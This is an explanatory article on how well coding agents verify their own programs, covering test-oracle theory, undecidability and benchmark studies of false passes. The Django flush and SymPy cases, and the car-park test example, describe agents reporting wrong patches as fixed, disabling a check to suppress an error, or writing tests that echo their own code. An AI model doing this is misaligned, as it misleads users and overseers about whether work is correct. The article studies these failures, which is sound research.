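# Can coding agents tell when their own programs are correct?

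## What does it take to know that a program is correct?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and decides for itself when a programming task is finished. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works on it, sometimes for hours, then returns a message that the task is done. Often nobody has read every line of the new code by then. The reliability of that message depends on which checks the agent ran and whether they could have caught a mistake.

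Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their central term, which dates from 1978, is "test oracle". An oracle is any procedure for deciding whether a program's observed behaviour is acceptable, such as comparing its output with a table of known answers, comparing it with an older version of the program, or having a person look at the screen. Most oracles rely on a specification, which is what the program is supposed to do, whether written down or only in someone's mind.

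### The agent's working loop

UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* describe three layers of software involved in each step an agent takes. The model chooses an action, such as running the project's tests. A program around the model, called the harness, checks that the user's rules permit the action and passes it to the operating system, which carries it out. The harness then adds the result (say, two tests failed and fourteen passed) to the text that the model works from in the next step. The cycle ends when the model decides to stop and gives an answer that requests no further action. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *How the agent loop works*, users can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but neither limit is set by default.

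*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a small task. A web service must not start until its PostgreSQL database is ready. The agent has to write a script that tries to connect to the database once a second, using an address stored in the service's settings. When the database responds, the script must print a message and then run whatever command the user supplied.

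The agent begins by reading the existing startup files. It then writes the script, including a few lines that split the address into host, port and database name. This script is a candidate, meaning a complete program that the agent could submit. The agent first tries it on an address with an explicit port number. PostgreSQL returns an error because the script has mistaken the host and port for the database name, and no database called "db:5432" exists. The agent removes its hand-written parsing and tests the new version before and after the database starts. Both tests pass, and the agent reports the task complete.

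Luo and colleagues call these checks self-verification and describe them with a little notation. Let *x* be the task instruction and *s* the state of the agent's working environment. An official evaluator *R\**(*x*, *s*) returns 1 if that state satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. The agent's own checks have an outcome *z*, which is "error", "no error" or "unresolved", the last covering checks that break down or time out before they give a usable result. The agent sees *z* and must decide from it whether to stop. It never sees *R\**. In research on coding agents, *R\** is usually a set of hidden tests, which the agent has no access to and which researchers use as a stand-in for the truth. (Hidden tests have errors of their own, which the next section takes up.)

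### Choosing inputs is the easier half

The check that exposed the bad parsing supplied an input, the address with a port number, and showed that the script failed on it. The failure was easy to recognize because the database returned an error message. If the faulty script had connected to a different database without an error, the same input would have triggered the same mistake, but the agent would have needed to know which database was the right one to detect it.

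Research on testing has made more progress on generating inputs than on checking outputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, reports many advances from nearly four decades of work on generating test inputs automatically. None of these advances helps to decide whether the resulting outputs are right, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

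*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) presents two tiny, almost identical programs meant to compute the factorial of a number, one in the language OCaml and one in Haskell. For the input 30, the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304 and the Haskell program returns 265252859812191058636308480000000. Neither crashes or prints a warning. Running them on a thousand more inputs would produce more disagreements without showing which program is right. The OCaml result must be wrong because the factorial of 30 has 10 as a factor and so ends in a zero, while the OCaml result ends in a 4. (Ordinary integers in OCaml have a fixed size, and products that exceed it wrap around silently.) Settling the disagreement took knowledge about factorials that came from outside both programs.

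Judging even a function with a one-sentence specification requires such outside knowledge. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research in which language models write oracles or act as oracles themselves, gives the example of a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To judge this answer, one has to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400.

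### Oracle, ground truth, soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues define a stimulus as anything that can influence the program, including its explicit inputs, configuration settings and the contents of a database. A response is anything an observer can measure, from printed output to running time and power consumption. A test is a sequence *a* of stimuli and responses. An oracle *D* is a partial function from such sequences to true (acceptable) or false (unacceptable). "Partial" means that *D* returns no verdict for some sequences, as with the "unresolved" checks above. For a program that squares its input, *D* could accept an input *i* and output *o* exactly when *o* = *i*².

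Alongside *D* they place the ground truth *G*, a conceptual oracle that returns a verdict on every sequence and is always right. Nobody possesses *G* except in trivial cases. Its use is to define two virtues of a real oracle:

- *D* is **sound** if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*). Everything the oracle accepts is in fact acceptable, so there are no false passes.
- *D* is **complete** if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The oracle accepts everything that is acceptable, so there are no false alarms.

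It is easy to make an oracle either sound or complete, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues note that in general an oracle cannot be both. A false alarm sends an agent back to repair correct code, which wastes time and may break something, while a false pass leads it to stop and report that a wrong program is finished.

These definitions concern a single test, whereas a correct program is one whose behaviour *G* would accept on every possible run. A wrong program can therefore pass testing because the oracle accepts a bad run or because, even with a flawless oracle, the agent never tried an input on which the program fails. These problems need separate remedies, a better oracle for the first and more inputs for the second.

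Barr and colleagues also allow for probabilistic oracles, whose verdict can differ from one consultation to the next. A language model acting as a judge fits this description. If such an oracle is right about a given sequence clearly more than half the time, the tester can get as close to certainty as desired by asking repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. But if the oracle is wrong about a particular sequence three times out of four, asking more times makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

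### Where oracles come from

The survey sorts oracles into four groups, according to what the tester has to work with.

Specified oracles use a formal statement of what the program should do. DAISTS, an early system for testing data structures, used equations for this. For a stack, one such equation states that adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged, unless the stack was already full. DAISTS runs both sides of the equation and compares the results. Programmers also use a lighter form, the assertion, which is a condition inside the code that must hold whenever execution reaches it. The main problem with specified oracles is that few projects have a formal specification, and those that exist often go out of date.

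Derived oracles take the expected behaviour from something that already exists. This can be documentation, or the previous version of the program if we assume that whatever worked before should still work. It can also be an independently written second program (a pseudo-oracle) or relations that must hold between several runs (metamorphic relations), which a later section covers. A tool called Daikon infers rules from the program's own runs, keeping every candidate rule that no run violated. People can filter these rules, but they often make mistakes. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people mislabelled half of the incorrect rules Daikon had inferred. Mughal and Bilal point out that an oracle that takes its expected answers from the current code catches later changes but misses any bug that is already present.

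Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the task, because they look for events that are faults in almost any program, such as crashes, memory leaks, or two processes each waiting forever for the other. The database's error message in the agent's session comes close to this type. Such oracles take little effort to use and work on nearly every program, so testers can feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. They cannot catch the error in the OCaml factorial, which returned a wrong number without crashing.

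When there is no other way to check a program's output, a person has to judge whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of human effort, and much of the research they describe is aimed at making each judgement easier. For instance, automatically generated text inputs tend to be gibberish. One group used a statistical model of language to make them more readable, and people then judged the program's outputs faster and more accurately.

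Language models have added a source of verdicts that fits none of the four groups. In what Mughal and Bilal call "model-parametric" verdicts, the model judges whether an output is right from what it learned in training, with no document, reference program or person to support the verdict. Just over half of the oracles in their 83 studies work without any specification, so they can be used on most code, which has none. But someone who disputes a verdict from one of these oracles has little to examine. Mughal and Bilal rank sources of authority by how well one could defend a verdict that rests on them. They say the ranking is conceptual, and it does not measure how often each kind of oracle is wrong.

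### Programs that nobody can test

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* examined the missing oracle, starting from the limit on inputs. If a program gives the right output on every input in a set that leaves out at least one possible input, infinitely many programs match it on that set but are wrong elsewhere. Simply changing a correct program's output for an input outside the set produces one. Such programs also arise by accident. A function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100.

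Testing is still useful because a well-chosen input, such as the year 1900 for a leap-year program, can rule out a likely mistake. But the test helps only if the tester knows what the answer should be. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if deciding whether its output is correct would take unreasonable effort. She distinguished three kinds of non-testable program.

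Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has, such as the result of a new simulation. Others produce too much output for anyone to check, even though any single line might be easy to verify. In both cases the tester at least knows that they have no complete way to check the output, and can fall back on what Weyuker called a partial oracle, the ability to recognise some answers as wrong without knowing the right one.

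In one of her examples, few people know the sine of 42 degrees, but anyone who remembers that sines lie between −1 and 1 can reject an answer of 3. Someone who remembers more school trigonometry can narrow the range to between 0.5 and about 0.707, because those are the sines of 30 and 45 degrees and the function rises between them. In another example, a company's comptroller may not know the firm's total assets to the dollar but can still see that a printed total of 300 dollars is wrong. The last-digit argument about the factorial of 30 was also a partial oracle.

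In Barr and colleagues' terms, a partial oracle like this returns "false" for impossible answers and no verdict on the rest, so it raises no false alarms. But if a tester treats every answer that isn't rejected as correct, every plausible wrong answer becomes a false pass. For example, none of the checks above would reject a program that gives 0.65 for the sine of 42 degrees, though the true value is about 0.669.

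*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) covers 137 papers on testing without an ordinary oracle and identifies five families of technique: comparison with other implementations, metamorphic testing, assertions, machine-learned oracles and statistical tests. All five assume the tester is aware of not having the answer.

In Weyuker's remaining kind of non-testable program, the tester lacks that awareness, having misunderstood what the program is supposed to do. The tester confidently relies on an oracle that belongs to a different specification. Suppose a programmer thinks that every fourth year is a leap year and writes a function that wrongly returns true for 1900. If the same programmer writes a test for 1900, they will expect true, and the test will pass. More likely they won't test 1900 at all, since someone who has never heard of the exception has no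 reason to choose it over 1904. The misunderstanding therefore affects both the choice of inputs and the verdict, and the test results give no sign of a problem.

This was Weyuker's reason for recommending independent testers. Someone who did not write the program and reads the specification afresh may also misread it, but has a fair chance of misreading it differently. The two readings will then differ, which gives the programmer and tester something to investigate.

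A coding agent that writes both a program and its tests has none of this protection. The same model derives both from one reading of the request, so a misreading can put the same mistake in both. The result is a shared error, where the program and tests agree with each other but are both wrong. In the session with the database script, the agent caught a mistake in how it carried out its plan. If it had misunderstood which address the service was supposed to use, its two final runs would have gone just as smoothly.

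Makers of coding agents have adopted a version of Weyuker's advice. O'Reilly's *Loop engineering* describes a Claude Code command, /goal, that lets the user set a stopping condition, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. After every turn, a separate, smaller model checks whether the condition holds, so the model that wrote the code does not also grade it. Codex has a similar command. This guards against an agent that stops too early or falsely reports success, but it is a weaker safeguard than an independent tester because the second model checks only the condition it is given. If the tests in the folder reflect the agent's own misreading of the task, an incorrect program can pass them and satisfy the condition.

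### What undecidability rules out

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Such properties are called undecidable, and computing the right answers is one of them.

A construction in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that an automatic judge that always finishes and never certifies a program falsely must fail to certify at least one program that has the property it checks for. Let *A* be such a judge, and let π be the property. The construction is a program that first runs *A* on its own text. If *A* certifies that the program has π, the program then behaves like one that lacks π. Otherwise, it behaves like one that has π. Certifying the program would make the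 certificate false, so *A* must withhold it, and the program therefore has π.

Bernardi and colleagues explain that no tool can decide any property of any program, fully automatically and in finite time. Much is still possible in practice if one of these demands is relaxed. For example, whether a program ever halts is undecidable in general, but it is decidable for restricted languages that are still rich enough for writing device drivers. The type systems built into many programming languages guarantee the absence of certain errors but reject some harmless programs. They are therefore sound and incomplete, in the vocabulary above, and programmers still find them useful.

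Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular functions, and an agent has to judge only the one program it has just written. Undecidability was no obstacle in another session that Luo and colleagues reproduce, where the task was to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* using the proof checker Coq. The agent's first version failed to compile, and the checker identified the faulty line. The second version compiled, and the official evaluator accepted it.

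That task was unusually helpful in that the theorem to prove was already written down. Rice's theorem and the ways around it all concern a property that is already specified, but a coding agent usually has to work out the property from a few sentences of instruction. It would be easy to write a valid proof that the faulty leap-year function returns true exactly when 4 divides the year, but the function would still be wrong about 1900.

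## How often do agents notice that a finished program is wrong?

To measure how well agents catch their own mistakes, researchers need to know whether the program was correct when the agent checked it. A session log shows only what the check found, and the final grade can be misleading because the agent may have repaired or broken the program since the check. Luo and colleagues therefore replayed sessions to the point just before the agent started checking, then graded the program as it stood.

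### Grading the first complete program

Ten language models each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times, which produced 2,669 usable sessions. In this benchmark, an agent uses a command line to carry out jobs such as completing a formal proof. All ten models worked in the same harness, Terminus-2, whose standing instructions do not tell the model to check its work.

In each session, the researchers found the point where the agent first had a complete candidate. They replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official evaluator on the result. This produced a valid grade in 98% of the replays. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's first round of checks on that candidate, before any repair.

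Three language models separately read the logs, without seeing the official grade. Each marked where the first candidate was complete, whether the agent checked it, and what the checks showed, and the majority vote set each label. On 20 sessions whose labels people had corrected by hand, the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time. All three agreed on the exact location of the candidate in 74% of sessions, and on what the checks showed in 85%. Because the labels are this noisy, differences of a few points between agents mean little.

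A check was labelled as exposing an error if its output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent at first overlooked this. The detection rate therefore measures how often evidence of an error appeared in the output, and agents may have noticed it less often. A narrow check, such as confirming that a required file exists, was labelled a pass if it found nothing wrong.

| What the study measured | Average | Range across agents |
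|---|---|---|
| Complete candidates that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Wrong candidates whose checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct candidates that passed the checks | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Passes that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

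Agents almost always checked their work without being told to, but nearly four in ten wrong candidate programs passed those checks. When a check reported an error, the candidate was nearly always wrong, but the agent ended with a correct program only about half the time.

The strongest agents caught a smaller share of their wrong programs than weaker agents did. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 caught between 49% and 58%, while six weaker models from the Qwen family caught between 63% and 72%. A likely reason is that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as programs that crash on the first run, so their remaining errors are harder to find. The four stronger models fixed 68% to 76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24% to 55% for the Qwen models.

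Agents with higher repair rates also tended to have higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents). A model that is good at programming will tend to score well on both, so the correlation does not show that repair skill causes an agent's success.

All of this concerns only the first round of checks, and agents often keep working after it. Of every 100 first candidates from GPT-5.5, about 49 were correct. Its checks exposed errors in about 25 of the other 51, and it repaired about 19 of those, which would bring the total to 68. But GPT-5.5 finished with 79% of tasks correct. Most of the other 11 points must come from the agent later fixing wrong candidates that had passed the first round.

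A first pass is therefore weaker evidence than the final message that a task is done. The share of sessions that ended with a correct program is a closer guide to that message, though some sessions may have ended without one. It was 57% on average and 79% for the best agents, up from an average of 32% for first candidates. (Luo and colleagues also trained models to check their work better, which a later section covers.)

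### What a pass is worth

It may seem odd that a pass was right only about half the time when the checks accepted 90% of correct candidates and caught 61% of wrong ones. The explanation is that most first candidates were wrong, so false passes had many more chances to occur. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *c* the share of correct candidates that pass, and *m* the share of wrong candidates that pass. Then

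P(correct | pass) = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

The averages in the table give *c* ≈ 0.90 and *m* ≈ 0.39. If 31 of 100 candidates are correct, which is close to the study's average, about 28 of those 31 pass, and so do about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. A program that passes then has a 28/55 chance of being correct, or roughly 51%.

Now suppose an agent with equally good checks gets 80 of 100 candidates right on the first attempt. About 72 correct candidates and 8 wrong ones pass, so about 90% of the candidates that pass are correct, even though the checks are no better.

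These two results are reconstructed from averages, and no agent in the study had exactly these rates. An agent that was right 80% of the time might catch fewer of its errors, as the stronger agents in the study did. Even if it caught only half of them, a pass would still be right about 88% of the time.

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent in the study, caught 70% of its wrong candidates, while GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, caught 50%. Yet when Qwen3.5-9B passed a candidate, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's passes were right more often because 49% of its first candidates were correct, compared with only 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's. The share of passes that are right therefore can't be used alone to compare how well agents check their programs, because it also depends on how often they write correct ones.

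Error signals become less reliable as agents improve. If 80 of 100 candidate programs were correct, checks of average accuracy would flag about 12 of the 20 wrong programs and about 8 of the correct ones, so an error signal would be right about 60% of the time. The study shows the start of this trend, with error signals right 99% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 85% for Opus 4.8. An agent that is usually right should therefore look for a fault in its test before changing the program.

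Newer agents may be getting closer to the 80% case. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026. That score measures accuracy at the end of the session and comes from a different harness, so the share of first candidates that were correct was probably lower.

### Errors in the hidden tests

The calculations so far rely on the official evaluator being right, but it can be wrong in either direction. If it accepts a wrong program that also passed the agent's checks, the agent gets credit for a correct pass. If it rejects a correct program that passed the agent's checks, the agent is counted as having missed an error.

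Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, while its tests expected output in Spark SQL, a different dialect. Nine tasks depended on outside resources that had since changed, and eight allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution. Most of these faults made correct solutions fail. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the older version, reports that the fixes raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed their ranking. Luo and colleagues used the repaired tasks, although more faults may remain. Version 4.0 included fixes to another 19 tasks.

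Researchers have audited the tests of another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, more thoroughly. Its 500 tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The project's developers wrote most of the hidden tests to accompany their own fix, known as the reference patch. They wanted to check that particular patch, so they had no reason to consider every way another patch could be right or wrong.

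### A test that accepts the wrong flush

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces how one wrong patch passed an official test. The task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often collect output in a buffer before sending it on, and calling the `flush` method sends whatever is waiting. Django wraps its output streams, and calling `flush` on the wrapper had no effect on the stream underneath. The task was to make the wrapper pass the call on.

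An agent running the model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the wrapper's `write` method instead, so that every write also flushed the stream underneath. Calling `flush` on the wrapper still did nothing. The official test replaces the stream's own `flush` with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. The test then does the following:

1. It writes "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. It calls `flush` on the wrapper.
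3. It writes "OK" to the wrapper.
4. It checks that the mock has received a call.

With Qwen's patch, steps 1 and 3 each call the mock, but step 2 does not. The check in step 4 still passes because it only tests whether the mock was called at some point. The patch also passed the other official checks that Gao ran, and the agent reported that the problem was fixed.

Gao's stricter test clears the mock's record after a write, calls `flush` on the wrapper and checks for a new call. Qwen's patch fails this test, while Django's own fix and a patch by another model, Devstral, pass it. Qwen's patch also raises an error when the wrapper writes to an output object that has no `flush` method, which worked before. This error is a fault even if one excuses the failed test because text now reaches the screen after every write.

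The official test gives the same results for the Qwen and Devstral patches, so no rule that relies on that test alone can tell them apart. Another weakness is that the correct patches still pass when step 2 is deleted, apparently because Python flushes the stream when it discards the wrapper.

The agent in this experiment had access to the official test's result, so giving an agent the official tests does not always prevent a false pass. The experiment covered only one issue and one patch and cannot show how common such errors are.

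### How many passing patches are wrong?

Estimates of how many passing SWE-bench patches are wrong range from about a tenth to nearly a third. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as wrong.

The lowest estimate is from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches from three agents and estimated that about 11% of those that passed the benchmark were incorrect. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to compare each passing patch with the reference patch, and these tests found differences in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong.

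One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, creating the point (1, 2) produced an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher figure by strengthening the tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and added a test to reject each one that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

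New tests written with access to the reference patch may require details that only that patch has. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found this fault in 53 and corrected it. Without those 53 tasks, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%.

Many of the rejected patches handled the case in the official test but not others. In one Django task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The official test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other values, such as numbers. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

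The largest estimate is for one model, Claude Opus 4.8. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) used a language model to search for tests that the agent's patch failed and the reference patch passed. Excluding every patch for which the search found such a test lowered Opus's score from 85.0% to 58.2%. This removed about 32% of the passing patches. The paper gives that share as 26.8%, which is the share of all tasks.

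This figure is close to the 29.6% of patches that Wang and colleagues found to behave differently from the reference, and the two measure much the same thing. A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, since bug reports often leave details open. Wang and colleagues found that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong. If the same proportion held here, about 9% of Opus 4.8's passing patches would be certainly wrong, but the proportion came from older agents and may not apply to Opus 4.8. Still, the evidence fits a false-pass rate between a tenth and a fifth better than a rate of a third.

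### Correct patches that fail

Hidden tests also fail some correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82), or a sixth of the whole benchmark.

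In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one task imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a SymPy function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults.

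A model can sometimes pass such tests because it remembers the answer. One Django task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled while working on the task that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, presumably because the projects' code was in their training data. Passing one of these tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would do on new code.

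OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that were too weak. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents working under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

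Errors of this size would change how often a pass is right by several percentage points. In the worked example, the evaluator judged 28 of the 55 passing candidates correct. If a tenth of those 28 were really wrong, a pass would be right about 46% of the time instead of 51%. If instead three of the 27 that the evaluator rejected were really correct, the figure would be about 56%. The SWE-bench audits cannot show which kind of error is more common in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but neither adjustment would make a first pass strong evidence that a program is correct for the average agent in the study.

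### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even a perfect test of behaviour would cover only part of what a software project wants from a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a human or a model had written each one.

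The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. Even then, about half of the AI patches that passed the hidden tests would not have been accepted. Across all tasks, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

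Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result does not show that half of the passing patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

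METR also asked the maintainers about a few patches that had failed the hidden tests, and they found valid patches for only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI found faults in a much larger share of the tasks it audited (59.4%), but it had chosen tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. It also counted tasks whose tests or descriptions were faulty, and an agent can fail such a task with a patch that really is wrong.

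## Can an agent's own tests serve as its oracle?

Outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests. An agent has the user's request, any tests already in the project, and the tests it writes itself. When it reports "42 tests passed", how much the user should trust the program depends largely on where the agent got the expected results. Tests whose expected results come from the request can catch coding mistakes, but if the results come from the code itself, the tests will mostly confirm whatever the code already does. Neither kind helps much if the agent has misread the request.

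### How a test and a program come to share an error

Suppose a user asks for a function that computes the charge in a car park: "The first hour is free. After that, each started hour costs 2 euros. No stay exceeds 24 hours." The model takes "each started hour" to mean each completed hour and writes this:

```python
def fee(minutes):
    if minutes <= 60:
        return 0
    return 2 * ((minutes - 60) // 60)   # // rounds down
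```

Then it writes a test. It picks a stay of 150 minutes, reasons that the 90 minutes after the free hour contain one full hour, and expects a charge of 2 euros:

```python
assert fee(150) == 2
```

The test passes, but a driver who stays 150 minutes has started a second paid hour and owes 4 euros, so both the function and the test are wrong. The test `assert fee(150) == 4` would have exposed the mistake with the same input.

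Now suppose the model understood the request but wrote the wrong rounding. If it works out the expected charge from the request, it gets 4, the test fails, and the agent finds the error. But it may instead read or run its own code, get 2, and write that into the test. The test then passes despite the error, as it did when the model misread the request. A language model can easily make this mistake because it generates each word based on all the text so far, which usually includes the faulty code by the time it writes the tests.

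An agent can also choose bad inputs for its tests. It might test a stay of −30 minutes, which is outside the specification. If the test expects a charge of 0, a good program that reports an error for negative times will fail, and the agent may then change that program to pass the test. Or the agent might test only stays of 30, 120 and 180 minutes. Each of these tests is correct, but the charge is the same under both readings of the request, so the right and wrong programs both pass. To distinguish them, the agent would also need to test a stay that ends partway through a paid hour.

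### Wrong values and invalid inputs

Small models often get a test's expected output wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, to write complete tests for programming contest problems. For 114 of the problems, the researchers had three programs that the contest site had accepted. On inputs where all three programs gave the same output, the smaller model's expected output matched it 28% of the time, and the larger model's 50%. This task is hard because the model has to solve a contest problem without running any code.

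A common way around this is to run one accepted program on the generated input and use its output as the expected value. This prevents wrong expected values but not invalid inputs. A program written for positive numbers will often return something for a negative one, and a wrong program may return something different, so the test seems to have found a fault. Liang and colleagues studied a method that makes small changes to generated inputs. When one accepted program supplied the expected outputs, the changed inputs caught about 12 percentage points more wrong programs than the originals did. When the other accepted programs also had to agree on each input, the gain fell to about 2 points. Two doctoral students then examined 300 of the inputs that had failed this stricter check and jointly judged about 94% of them invalid.

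### Missing cases

With a stronger model and a precise specification, most expected values are correct, and the main problem becomes missing test cases. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a full set of tests for each. The agents did not see the applications, so they had no code to copy from. To evaluate the tests, the researchers made an average of 74 broken versions of each application, with each version violating one requirement.

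Nearly all (96%) of the tests Claude Opus 5 wrote passed on the real application, so few of its expected values were wrong. But its tests caught only 55.5% of the broken versions. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%, and the other four agents' tests caught between 19% and 38%. Failure to understand the specifications doesn't fully explain these low scores, because when Opus 5 and Astra wrote the applications from the same documents, their programs passed 92% and 93% of the reference tests.

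One of the applications, ast-grep, searches source code for patterns, and its specification allows a search over several files at once. A broken version ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught the fault because it had written a test with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only tested searches of one file. Opus 5 missed the fault in another broken version of ast-grep, which generated a script for the Zsh command shell when asked for one for Elvish, a different shell. Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the right commands, and the Zsh script met both conditions.

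Letting Sol run the real application while writing its tests barely improved their ability to catch bugs. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of broken versions caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Pooling the tests of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash helped a little more, raising the share of broken versions caught from 54% for Opus 5 alone to 59%. The remaining 41% got past all three models, which suggests that a second model often won't think of what the first one forgot.

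Egashira and colleagues deliberately favoured faults that only one reference test could catch. Such faults are harder to find than most, so these percentages don't measure the share of everyday bugs that agents miss. However, the specifications in the study are far clearer than what agents usually get, and typically run to more than 5,000 words. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, the share of broken versions that Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The share of its tests that were valid also fell, from 87% to 75%, because vague specifications again led to wrong expected values.

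### Tests that mirror the program

Older test-generation tools are designed to base their tests on the program's current behavior. EvoSuite, a well-known tool for Java, turns that behavior into assertions, so it misses any bug already in the program. Researchers hoped language models would do better, because they can guess what code is supposed to do from its names and comments.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini, on code from 24 Java projects. The researchers paired correct and deliberately broken code with correct and wrong assertions, and asked the models to judge the assertions. In a separate task, the models wrote assertions. The models tended to go by what the code did rather than what its developers intended, and in some settings their accuracy was below 50%. They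 did better when the tests used developers' descriptive names instead of EvoSuite's mechanical ones, so the names probably supplied much of their information about the intended behaviour.

A follow-up study examined agents' routine practice of writing a program and then writing tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis had five models write ten solutions to each of a large set of short Python problems. For each problem, they chose the faulty solution that failed the fewest official tests, excluding any that failed more than half. The model then wrote tests for that program. A fault counted as detected only if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

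Tests that a model wrote from the problem description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Tests it wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14%, and all five models showed a drop. When a model could see the code, also giving it the description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Telling the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests afterwards, did not make up for the drop.

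The tests written from the description alone must have had better expected values, because neither the number of tests nor the choice of inputs explains why they found more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it had to question its own tests, yet the smaller set found more faults. In many cases, tests from the description also reached the fault less frequently than the others, meaning that they contained fewer inputs on which the faulty program behaved differently from the correct one. Tests that a model writes while looking at the code often reach the fault but expect the wrong answer.

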